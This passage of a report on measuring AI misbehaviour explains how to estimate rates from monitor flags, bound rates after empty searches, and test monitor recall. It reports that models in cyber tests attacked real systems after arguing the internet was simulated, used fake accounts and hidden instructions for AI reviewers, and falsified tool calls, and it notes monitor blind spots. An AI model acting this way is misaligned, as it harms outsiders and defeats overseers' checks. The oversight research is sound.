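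Anthropic first reread the model's reasoning. When Mythos 5 ran into PyPI's bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. Mythos 5 clearly treated evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. But when Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems.

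Part of that gap could be reasonable. The fresh copies saw the outputs without the earlier context, including the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. That statement should lower the prior odds that anything was real. But it cannot justify Mythos 5's tendency to read signs of a real environment as further proof of an elaborate simulation, because low prior odds do not change which way evidence points.

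The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers promised that no operator would read them, compared with 13% otherwise. When it conceded a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

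These answers are hard to use as evidence because their wording depends on how the question is phrased. Reruns don't rely on the model's account of itself. The researchers edited the transcript at a chosen point, let the model continue, and had another model grade what it did. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was fake, evidence that the internet was real should have made it attack less.

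Adding such evidence just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, stayed at about 45%. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated route instead.

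The same method gave a different diagnosis for Opus 4.7, whose main failing was that it never checked whether it had permission. The model usually answered that the company was real, but also that the model was authorized to attack it. Adding a registration record for a long-established business hardly changed how often the model touched the company's site (69% before, 67% after). A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, nearly all of it reading rather than tampering, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

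Finally, Anthropic used interpretability tools, which are meant to read a model's internal activity, including one that translates that activity into sentences. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 called its environment simulated. For 44 of them, the tool's output suggested that the model was representing the environment as real. This is weak evidence, as Anthropic says, because the tool's sentences are sometimes fabricated. To turn 44 out of 234 into a likelihood ratio, a researcher would also need to know how often the tool gives the same output when the environment really is simulated.

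I find the reruns the most convincing of these results. They compare the same model with and without one change, so a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides. They show that the July explanation is inadequate for Mythos 5, although it was still the misconfiguration that let the model reach real systems. They do not prove that Mythos 5 lied. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading or that it tried to hide its actions.

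The four methods all start from the same transcripts, and several use Claude models as graders, so they aren't four independent confirmations. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, although here its revised finding was less favorable to itself. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the transcripts for a separate investigation.

### The British replay study

A separate incident provides a partial check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of those were among the 43 runs with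 Mythos 5.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might review the code. The test deliberately included internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", although the agent still treated the developers as part of the exercise. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

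In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why the model attacked. When a long session no longer fits in a model's memory, the model writes a summary of its work. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was outside the authorized targets and that an attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 then resumed the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions. Separately, the researchers asked it about the maintainer and the rules.

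After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs. This is a stronger version of Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 could acknowledge the danger and continue anyway.

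The two studies' results seem to conflict on the effect of plain statements, since a single line had stopped the PyPI upload by its original route. The position of the warning may explain the difference. Anthropic found that a reminder of the rules made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time if it came right before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary that also contained the model's plans for the attack.

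The British researchers also examined Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project as a sign that an AI agent ran the account. But human programmers who use Claude keep such files too, so the file's likelihood ratio is close to one. The researchers cataloged 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favored the conclusion that let the model continue, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes favor the opposite conclusion.

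As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. To see whether it had learned something that justified this, Järviniemi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 Mythos 5's actions and their results, but not its reasoning. They told Opus 5 to ignore the prior odds and judge the likelihood ratio. In 18 of the 25 runs, Opus 5 judged that the results were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It found no evidence either way in six runs and evidence for a link in one. A reviewer of logs could use the same method, which keeps the suspect's account of the evidence away from the person or model weighing it.

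AISI worked closely with Anthropic, so the two investigations are not fully independent. But AISI studied a different attack in a different environment, and it found a similar gap between what models said and what they did in models from OpenAI. In its main comparison, six of the seven models often attacked in conditions where they answered that a real person would be harmed. The gap was clear in only three models when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

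### What reruns cannot show

A rerun measures what a model tends to do from a given point, but a developer may want to know why it did something once. In July, for example, Anthropic took some comfort that the internal research model had stopped when it recognized a real company. When researchers reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so a developer should not count on it to stop again.

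Even the 5.5% is hard to extrapolate to longer runs. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop.

A rerun also keeps everything in the transcript before the edit. Earlier attacks in the transcript may encourage the model to attack again, so the result may partly reflect their influence. AISI's replays also didn't start exactly where the incident had, because the model's original summary called real people "personas" and the researchers replaced this with neutral wording before adding any clarifications.

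The model may also recognize that it is in a test, which can bias the result in either direction. If it correctly concludes that the scenario isn't real, it may attack more freely than it would in a real one. If it suspects that someone is testing its alignment, it may behave better. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay analysis because the model so often suspected it was in a simulation. In 89% of runs across a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated.

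Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs in those scenarios, though it identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Newer Claude models attacked much less but suspected a test much more often, so AISI could not tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better alignment.

The measured rate of misbehavior also depends on the test setup. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 1%. In Anthropic's version, which counted a wider range of severe actions and used an automated tester that tried to provoke them, the rates were 82% for Mythos 5 and 31% for Opus 5. Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often in both tests, but neither test measures how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

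### Mistakes by human reviewers

People eventually have to decide what a hit shows, and they can accept a false claim or dismiss a true one. FBI examiners did both in the Mayfield case. They confirmed a false fingerprint match, then dismissed the Spanish police's warning that the prints did not agree. Anthropic's July report dismissed a different kind of warning, Mythos 5's own remark that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". The report quoted the remark but accepted the model's explanation of why it did not apply.

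False confirmations are the bigger danger when most hits are innocent. Suppose a reviewer reads all the hits from the earlier search, about seven true and 5,000 false, and confirms 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. That produces about 6.5 true confirmations and 50 false ones, so nearly nine in ten confirmed cases are wrong.

A second reviewer with the same error rates, working independently, would reduce the false confirmations to 0.5 and the true ones to 5.8. But if the second reviewer knows the first one's verdict and accepts half of the false confirmations, 25 remain, and about four in five confirmed cases are still wrong.

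Blind review is meant to preserve that independence. The developer hides the monitor's score, its explanation and any earlier verdict from the reviewers, and mixes the hits with unflagged transcripts of similar length from the same tasks. Suppose the reviewers find misbehavior in ten of 50 hits, but also in nine of 50 unflagged transcripts. Nearly all the unflagged transcripts should be free of misbehavior, so the reviewers are probably mistaking ordinary work for misbehavior, and their ten confirmations are weak evidence that the hits are real.

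But unflagged transcripts may be too easy. A reviewer who judges them all correctly could still be fooled by innocent transcripts that resemble misconduct. The mixture should include some transcripts that the monitor flagged and that outside records later cleared. It should also include known true cases, to measure how often reviewers dismiss real misbehavior. If reviewers dismiss three of ten planted cases, they may also have dismissed real misbehavior among the monitor's hits.

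The order in which a reviewer reads the evidence also matters. The FBI's examiners found features in the blurred Madrid print after they had seen them in Mayfield's. A reviewer of an AI log can reduce the risk of a similar error by recording what the actions and their results show before reading the model's reasoning. Anthropic's monitor caught the internal research model only because of what the model had written, so skipping the reasoning would be a mistake.

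Reviewers should also give a separate verdict on each of the three claims. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's own account. If the review form has a single box marked "misaligned", two reviewers who agree about what Mythos 5 did could fill it in differently because they disagree about what it knew, and nobody reading the form could tell why.

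## Estimating how common a behavior is

A confirmed hit shows that a model has misbehaved at least once, but not how often it misbehaves. Developers need the rate to tell whether a new version is better or a fix has worked. The simplest estimate is the share of transcripts that the monitor flags, but this can be badly wrong. In the search of 10 million transcripts, the monitor flags 1%, but only one in a million contains the behavior, so the flagged share is 10,000 times too high.

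The flagged share can be too low when a behavior is common. If half of all transcripts contained the behavior, the same monitor, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, would flag only 45.5% of the log. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows where the error changes direction for AI judges, which are models that grade other models' outputs. In this report's notation, that point is a true rate of f/(f + 1 − r), or about 9% for this monitor. The flagged share overstates true rates below that point and understates those above it.

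### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that works equally well for monitors. True cases make up a share b of the log, and the monitor flags r of them. Innocent transcripts make up 1 − b, and it flags f of those. Therefore:

flagged share = rb + f(1 − b)

Subtracting f from both sides leaves b(r − f) on the right, so:

b = (flagged share − f)/(r − f)

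Suppose the behavior occurs in 1% of transcripts. The monitor correctly flags 0.9% of the log and mistakenly flags another 0.99%, for a total of 1.89%. Subtracting the 1% false positive rate leaves 0.89%. Dividing that by 0.89, which is the 90% detection rate minus the 1% false positive rate, gives the true rate of 1%.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this formula at Pinterest to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks the site's rules. They apply it when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, and otherwise report the measured rate. For rare violations, f matters far more than recall. If the true rate and f are both 0.1%, false alarms add 0.1 percentage points to the measured rate, while 90% recall subtracts only 0.01 points.

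The developer has to measure r and f on labeled transcripts, and errors in those measurements carry over into b. Lee and colleagues calculate the standard error of the corrected rate as:

√(q(1 − q)/n + (1 − b)²f(1 − f)/n₀ + b²r(1 − r)/n₁) / (r − f)

Here q is the share of transcripts flagged, n is the number searched, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of innocent transcripts and true cases that people have labeled. With 10 million transcripts, the first term is almost zero. If the true rate is 1% and the developer has labeled 1,000 innocent transcripts and 100 true cases, the estimate is 1% give or take 0.7 percentage points. With 10,000 labeled innocent transcripts, the margin falls to about 0.2 points. Labeling more true cases would hardly reduce the margin, because b² is tiny. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set first and then dividing the remaining labels according to where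 the errors are.

### Where the correction fails

For a behavior that occurs once in a million transcripts, no realistic number of labels is enough to estimate its rate accurately. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate f shifts the estimate by 0.1/0.89 percentage points, or about 1,100 per million. Measuring f even that accurately takes about 38,000 labeled innocent transcripts. Estimating the behavior's rate to within one per million would take about 48 billion.

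The developer also can't estimate f by treating every flag on ordinary traffic as false, as one might when forecasting false alarms. That makes f equal to the flagged share, so the corrected rate is zero however common the behavior is.

Chance can push the flagged share below the measured f, which makes the estimate negative. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, say this often happens, and criticize surveys that treat a test's error rates as known. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, replaces negative estimates with zero. Such a zero means only that the judge's errors could explain all of its positive verdicts. The judge's false positive rate of 3.2% comes from three mistakes on 94 pairs, so the true rate could easily be 1% or 9%, and the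 paper resamples these counts to include that uncertainty in its intervals.

If r equals f, the formula divides by zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that a monitor gives no information about b if it flags true cases and innocent transcripts equally often.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case from a company that makes a food-ordering agent. In 100 generated test conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, there was nothing to correct into an estimate of how common defects were. Part of the cause was that nobody had connected an AI judge's scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written down a suspected bug in 125.

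Comparing models is also difficult because a monitor may make more mistakes on one model than on another. Suppose two versions both misbehave in 1% of transcripts, but the newer one writes in a style that raises f from 1% to 1.2%. A developer who measured f only on the older version will estimate the newer one's rate at about 1.2% and wrongly conclude that it misbehaves more often.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a real example in which AI judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the more accurate model appear worse, with high confidence. For one judge, r − f was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. The smaller r − f is, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and a model's actual ones. Fiedler recommends measuring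 r − f separately for each model before sharing error rates between them.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from human labels on a random sample and uses the monitor to adjust them. In its simplest form:

estimate = share of cases in the sample + (flagged share of the log − flagged share of the sample)

If reviewers find cases in 1.2% of the sample, and the monitor flags 2.1% of the sample but only 1.9% of the log, the sample probably contained slightly too many cases. Subtracting the 0.2-point difference gives an estimate of 1.0%. Fiedler reports that a refined version of this method performed well in simulations where the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates failed. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found it more precise. However, Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the labeled sample comes from different traffic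 than the log. The method also needs some true cases in the sample, and a random sample rarely includes any when the behavior is rare.

### Reviewing a sample from each score band

The developer can avoid relying on r and f by dividing the log into bands by the monitor's score and having people read a random sample from each. Multiplying the share of cases in each sample by the size of its band gives an estimate of the number of cases in that band, and adding these gives an estimate for the whole log. The monitor's mistakes make this estimate less precise but don't bias it.

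Suppose again that 1% of 10 million transcripts contain the behavior, and that reviewers can read 2,000. With just two bands, the results might be:

| Band | Transcripts | Read | Cases found | Transcripts represented by each one read | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 189,000 | 460 | 219 | 411 | 90,000 |
| Not flagged | 9,811,000 | 1,540 | 2 | 6,371 | 12,700 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 221 | | 102,700 |

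Reviewers found cases in 11% of the transcripts they read, but that rate is high only because they read so many flagged ones. Weighting each transcript by the number of transcripts it represents corrects for this and gives a rate of about 1%. Statisticians call this a Horvitz-Thompson estimate.

The table divides the reviews among the bands by Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) says gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget. Each band gets reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of the results within it. If a share c of a band are cases, the spread is √(c(1 − c)), which is largest when half are cases and zero when all or none are. The unflagged band has little spread but is so large that it gets three-quarters of the reviews. This allocation gives a margin of roughly 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.20 for an even split and 0.44 for 2,000 transcripts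 picked at random from the whole log.

Nobody knows c before reading the transcripts. If reviewers start with a pilot of 100 unflagged transcripts, they have a 90% chance of finding no cases. The estimated spread is then zero, so the formula assigns no further reviews to the unflagged band, even though it contains a tenth of all cases. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation worse than an even split. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimates the spread from a smaller model's uncertainty instead of from a pilot. A simpler precaution is to guarantee every band a minimum number of reviews. An even split loses little precision here.

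Pinterest's system gives each item its own chance of selection, based on its views and a risk score, instead of using bands. Over a year, this produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. A small minimum chance keeps every item eligible. In simulations, giving the score some influence narrowed the interval by 46%, but giving it far too much widened it again, almost threefold, because the few low-scoring items selected had very large weights. Dobi and colleagues therefore advise emphasizing the score only as much as needed to find enough violations.

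An AI can do some of the labeling, but people should check it independently. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) sampled passages from instruction files for AI agents, with roughly equal numbers from common and rare categories, and then reweighted. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 1,000 passages without seeing the human labels, and a researcher settled every disagreement. For another 500, the researcher reviewed labels the model had proposed and changed 8.4% of them. Because this review wasn't blind, the paper doesn't count the agreement on the rest as evidence that the labels are reliable.

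This method also fails for a behavior as rare as the one in the running example. If reviewers read 500 of the roughly 9.9 million unflagged transcripts and find no cases, the unflagged transcripts could still contain up to about 59,000 cases, at 95% confidence. To rule out even ten, reviewers would have to read about 2.6 million transcripts, which would take almost a thousand years at 50 a week.

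### Coding agents in the wild

Behaviors near 1% are within reach. In 2026 the AI research organization Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, based on about 8,600 real sessions. Some came from its own staff and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents. Transluce looked for two behaviors:

- **Overselling:** the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than the evidence supports.
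- **Monitor evasion:** the agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for example by disabling tests.

A case was severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In one severe case of overselling, a tool for asking the user questions returned 16 blank answers, and the agent invented the user's decisions and saved them as real.

To build the judges, the researchers had Claude Fable turn a description and some annotated transcripts into detailed instructions, then edited these by hand. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge had called severe, and compared its verdicts with a small hand-labeled set. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements. The judge was Claude Opus 5.

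| Sessions | Monitor evasion, all | Monitor evasion, severe | Overselling, all | Overselling, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 14.7% | 1.9% | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce staff | 0.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The rates for severe cases are probably the right order of magnitude. If the judge's recall for severe evasion were 80% and its false positive rate were between 0% and 1%, the Rogan-Gladen correction would put the true rate between 1.1% and 2.4%. The judge may well have missed cases, because it had to answer "not severe" when the transcript left room for doubt, and most of the checking was for false alarms. The researchers found lies by omission especially hard to catch.

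The rate also depends heavily on whose sessions are in the sample. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 severe cases of evasion, almost half the total, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review, and an agent can only evade a review that is required. Without those 41 cases, the rate would be about 1.1%. Because cases can cluster by user in this way, an interval that treats all sessions as independent is too narrow.

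Transluce warns against comparing models with these data, because people used different models for different tasks. Opus 4.7 oversold in 17% of its sessions and Opus 4.6 in 34%. Opus 4.7 had only 46 sessions, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The gap could exist because Opus 4.7 was given easier tasks. A fair comparison would give both models the same tasks.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) defined misalignment differently, counting it only when a developer objected to what the agent had done. Their first pass over 20,574 sessions extracted 29,896 episodes, and a second pass kept 16,118. Two experts reviewed a sample of those and judged 93% to be real. The definition excludes every failure that a developer missed or fixed without comment, so successful deception would not count. More than a quarter of the sessions came from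 SWE-chat, so the study is only partly independent of Transluce's.

### Rates of 1% and one in a million

A large sample can make an estimate look more certain than it is. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for *Who's in Charge?*. The classifier rated 0.076% of them as having a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. With so many conversations, sampling error is only about 0.004 percentage points. But if the classifier wrongly gave this rating to one conversation in 2,600, half of the reported cases would be false. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, but that doesn't rule out such errors, because a moderate case rated as severe is only one level off.

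The table compares the two rates from the examples, using the same monitor and 10 million transcripts.

| | Behavior in 1% of transcripts | Behavior in one transcript in a million |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100,000 | 10 |
| Flagged share | 1.89% | 1.00009% |
| Estimated rate if f is off by up to 0.1 points | 0.89% to 1.11% | 0 to about 1,100 per million |
| Cases expected in 2,000 random transcripts | 20 | 0.002 |

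For the rarer behavior, the developer can still count confirmed cases. If reviewers read all of the roughly 5,000 hits and correctly confirm seven, the log contains at least seven cases. Dividing by the pipeline's recall of 72% gives an estimate of about 10, with a range of 4 to 20 from chance alone. This calculation doesn't need f, because the reviewers have removed the false alarms. But it assumes the pipeline catches real misbehavior as often as it catches the test cases used to measure its recall. If it catches only 7% of real cases, the log contains about 100.

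## Judging a search that finds nothing

If reviewers read every hit from a search and reject them all, either the log contains no cases or the search missed them. How much an empty result shows depends on the number of transcripts and on recall, and recall is much harder to measure.

### The rule of three

If a behavior occurs at rate b and the search finds a share r of the cases, each transcript has a probability br of yielding a confirmed case. The chance that n independent transcripts yield none is:

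(1 − br)^n ≈ e^(−nbr)

This falls to 5% when nbr is about 3 (more exactly, 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20). At any higher rate, the search would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time. With 95% confidence, therefore:

b < 3/(nr)

With perfect recall this becomes 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An empty search of 10 million transcripts then puts an upper limit on the rate of 3 per 10 million. With 72% recall, as in the running example, the limit is about 4 per 10 million. With 5% recall it is 60 per 10 million, the same as from a search of 500,000 transcripts with perfect recall.

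Recall has to cover the whole search, including human review. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one true case in ten, recall falls from 72% to 65% and the limit rises to almost 5 per 10 million.

The limit applies to the model's underlying rate, which a developer needs to predict future behavior. Estimating how many cases this particular log contains requires a different calculation. If the log holds K cases and a search with recall r misses each one independently, it misses all of them with probability (1 − r)^K. At 72% recall, the search would miss both cases 8% of the time if there were two, and all three 2% of the time if there were three, so the log could easily contain one or two. At 5% recall, the log could contain 58, because the search would miss all of them 5% of the time.

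The probability that the rate is below the limit depends on the prior odds, so the 95% is not that probability. The developer should multiply the prior odds by a likelihood ratio of e^(−s), where s is the expected number of cases the search would find at the suspected rate.

| Suspected rate | Likelihood ratio at 72% recall | Likelihood ratio at 5% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.49 | 0.95 |
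| 1 in 1 million | 0.0007 | 0.61 |

A search with 72% recall that finds nothing practically rules out a misbehavior rate of one in a million, but only halves the odds of a rate of one in 10 million. With 5% recall, finding nothing is weak evidence against either rate.

All of this assumes that the transcripts are independent. Suppose the 10 million transcripts come from 1,000 environments, and the model misbehaves in nearly every run in environments with a certain fault, but never in the others. The search has then in effect examined only 1,000 environments. Even with perfect recall, finding nothing shows only that fewer than 0.3% of such environments have the fault.

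### Anthropic's three searches

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three in which Claude gained access to real organizations' systems. It announced them on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

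Anthropic had used AI agents to search so many transcripts quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the independent evaluator, and a scan of the missed set revealed a fourth incident. It dated from January, although the July announcement had put the earliest incidents in April.

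Anthropic then ran a much wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of subagents (agents launched by other agents). The first stage narrowed the set to 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported on September 9 that the search had found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

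If the last search had perfect recall, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of further incidents of about one in 160 million transcripts. The limit rises to one in 80 million at 50% recall and one in 8 million at 5%, which would still be a low rate.

But the low rate partly reflects working sandboxes. In an environment with no route to the internet, even a reckless model can't attack a stranger's server. A developer who wants to predict what Claude would do the next time somebody leaves a connection open by mistake would have to divide the seven harmful runs by the number of runs that had such a connection. If there were 700, the rate would be 1%, and if there were 70,000, it would be 0.01%. The first review doesn't provide that number, because its 141,006 runs are those in which Claude could have had access, whether or not it did.

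The last search also provides little evidence about misbehavior that stays inside a company's own systems. A model that fakes a test result or quietly weakens a safety experiment might not leave a web address in the transcript, so the first stage could discard the transcript before Claude read it. Anthropic reports only that it found nothing else as severe, so there may have been milder incidents.

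Even for attacks over the internet, the search depends on accurate transcripts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on giving outside evaluators access to AI companies, notes that during the Hugging Face incident OpenAI's agents learned to falsify their tool calls, so the commands and outputs in the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done. A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

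### Recall from known cases

One way to measure recall is to check whether a search finds cases the developer already knows about. Anthropic's last search found all four of these cases. With recall r, the chance of finding all four is r^4, which is about 5% when r is 47%. If the four were a fair sample of the incidents in the log, recall was probably above 47%.

The four incidents were probably not a fair sample. All came from tests by the same outside partner, so a search that could recognize one was more likely to recognize the rest. If they amount to a single independent test, the same calculation supports only the claim that recall is at least 5%. Counting the seven runs separately would raise that minimum to 65% if the search found them all, but four of those runs involved attacks on the same company. Anthropic also knew about the incidents before it designed the search, and a developer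 whose search missed a known incident would presumably fix it and try again.

Known cases are also easier to find than average, because somebody has already found them. On July 30, Anthropic's first search had found all three known incidents. By September, the same search had found three of the four known by then. That count still leaves out any incident that no search has recognized.

Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by trapping twice and counting how many they catch both times. Here, the first search found three incidents and the last found four, including the same three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3, or four, which would mean no incidents are missing. But the method assumes that the two searches miss incidents independently, and both used AI to look for much the same thing. An attack that escaped one search could well escape the other. If so, the estimate is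 too low. Comparing the transcripts with network records would be a better check, because those records don't depend on a model's reading of the text.

### Planting cases in real traffic

A developer who has few known cases can create some and run a seeded test, which means planting them in real traffic and counting how many the search finds. For its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic mixed five transcripts that people had produced in an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and its pipeline surfaced four of them.

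Finding four of the five cases is a recall of 80%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from roughly 28% to 99%. If the true recall were 28%, the pipeline would still find at least four of the five about 2.5% of the time. For an empty search of 10 million transcripts, the limit could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 11 per 10 million. If the developer had planted 100 cases and found 80, the interval would be 71% to 87%, and the limit would be close to 4 per 10 million at either end.

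The result also goes out of date, because Anthropic regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring the effect on recall. It had not run a similar test on the second stage of its other monitor, which reads only the model's outputs.

Recall depends even more on which test cases the developer plants. The table shows how often the pipeline's first stage flagged several kinds. The limits in the last column are calculated as if the current version of this monitor were the whole search, so the real limits would be higher.

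| Test cases | Early version | Current version | Limit after an empty search of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | 92% | 100% | 3 per 10 million |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless behavior or security risks | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 per 10 million |
| Hard cases from MonitorBench, a set of test attacks | 90% | 87% | 3 per 10 million |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of innocent activity | 68% | 63% | 5 per 10 million |
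| The same cases with 200,000 innocent tokens before and after | 5% | 32% | 9 per 10 million |
| The best attack strategy that a METR tester devised | about 0% | about 0% | none |

The current monitor caught all the synthetic transcripts but only five of the seven real ones. Seven is too few to prove a difference, but there are good reasons to expect one. People who plant cases can include only misbehavior they have thought of, and they may well have had the same kinds in mind when they wrote the monitor's instructions. They also want clearly bad cases, because otherwise nobody could say whether the monitor was wrong to ignore them. To test its other monitor, Anthropic prompted a model to adopt a misaligned persona and write out its reasoning. The monitor flagged 72% of the resulting samples, but a model that is actually misbehaving may never write that it is doing anything wrong.

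Among real cases, the pipeline found several of the most important dangerous actions during Mythos Preview's deployment, and several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. But it missed the two accidental mass deletions of cluster jobs.

Planted cases can also be harder to catch than real ones. METR's tester spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the pipeline, an advantage most models won't have. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit the known weaknesses competently unless its prompt described them. If that is right, a recall of zero on the best attack is better evidence of how the pipeline would handle a well-informed saboteur than of how it would handle ordinary recklessness.

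Low recall matters less if a model misbehaves repeatedly. With 32% recall and independent misses, a search has a 98% chance of catching at least one of ten attacks. Anthropic similarly argues that a model that attacks once would probably attack several times. It calculates that a model deciding independently whether to attack at each of many opportunities has at least a 63% chance of attacking either never or more than once.

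That calculation does not support the claim. At the attack rate Anthropic uses, the 63% combines a 37% chance of no attack with a 26% chance of two or more. A model that attacks at least once is therefore more likely to attack exactly once (58%) than more than once. The argument works better for a model that attacks more often, but repeated attacks do not make detection more likely if they are of a kind the monitor always misses.

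### Transcripts that nobody searched

Recall usually means the share of cases that the monitor finds among the transcripts it reads. If it reads only a random half of the traffic, the developer has to halve the recall. For 10 million transcripts and a pipeline with 72% recall, this raises the limit from about 4 to about 8 per 10 million.

Anthropic's coverage varies much more than this. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, about half of the tokens from its agent software reached the monitor that reads both prompts and outputs. The monitor sampled only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and the commentary says the cybersecurity incidents occurred in this category.

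Sampling at that rate would probably have missed even an attack that the monitor could recognize. The most aggressive of Opus 4.7's attacks on the real company lasted about 150 actions. If the monitor sampled each action with 0.2% probability, it would read 0.3 of them on average. When Anthropic later tested the monitor on this attack, the monitor flagged about half of the actions, so the expected number of flags would be 0.15 and the chance of no flag would be 86%.

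A developer can correct for random gaps in monitoring but not for systematic ones. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. The same paper reports that METR found Anthropic's monitoring did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code, its coding tool, and missed all calls to subagents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company expanded its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents after its own incidents.

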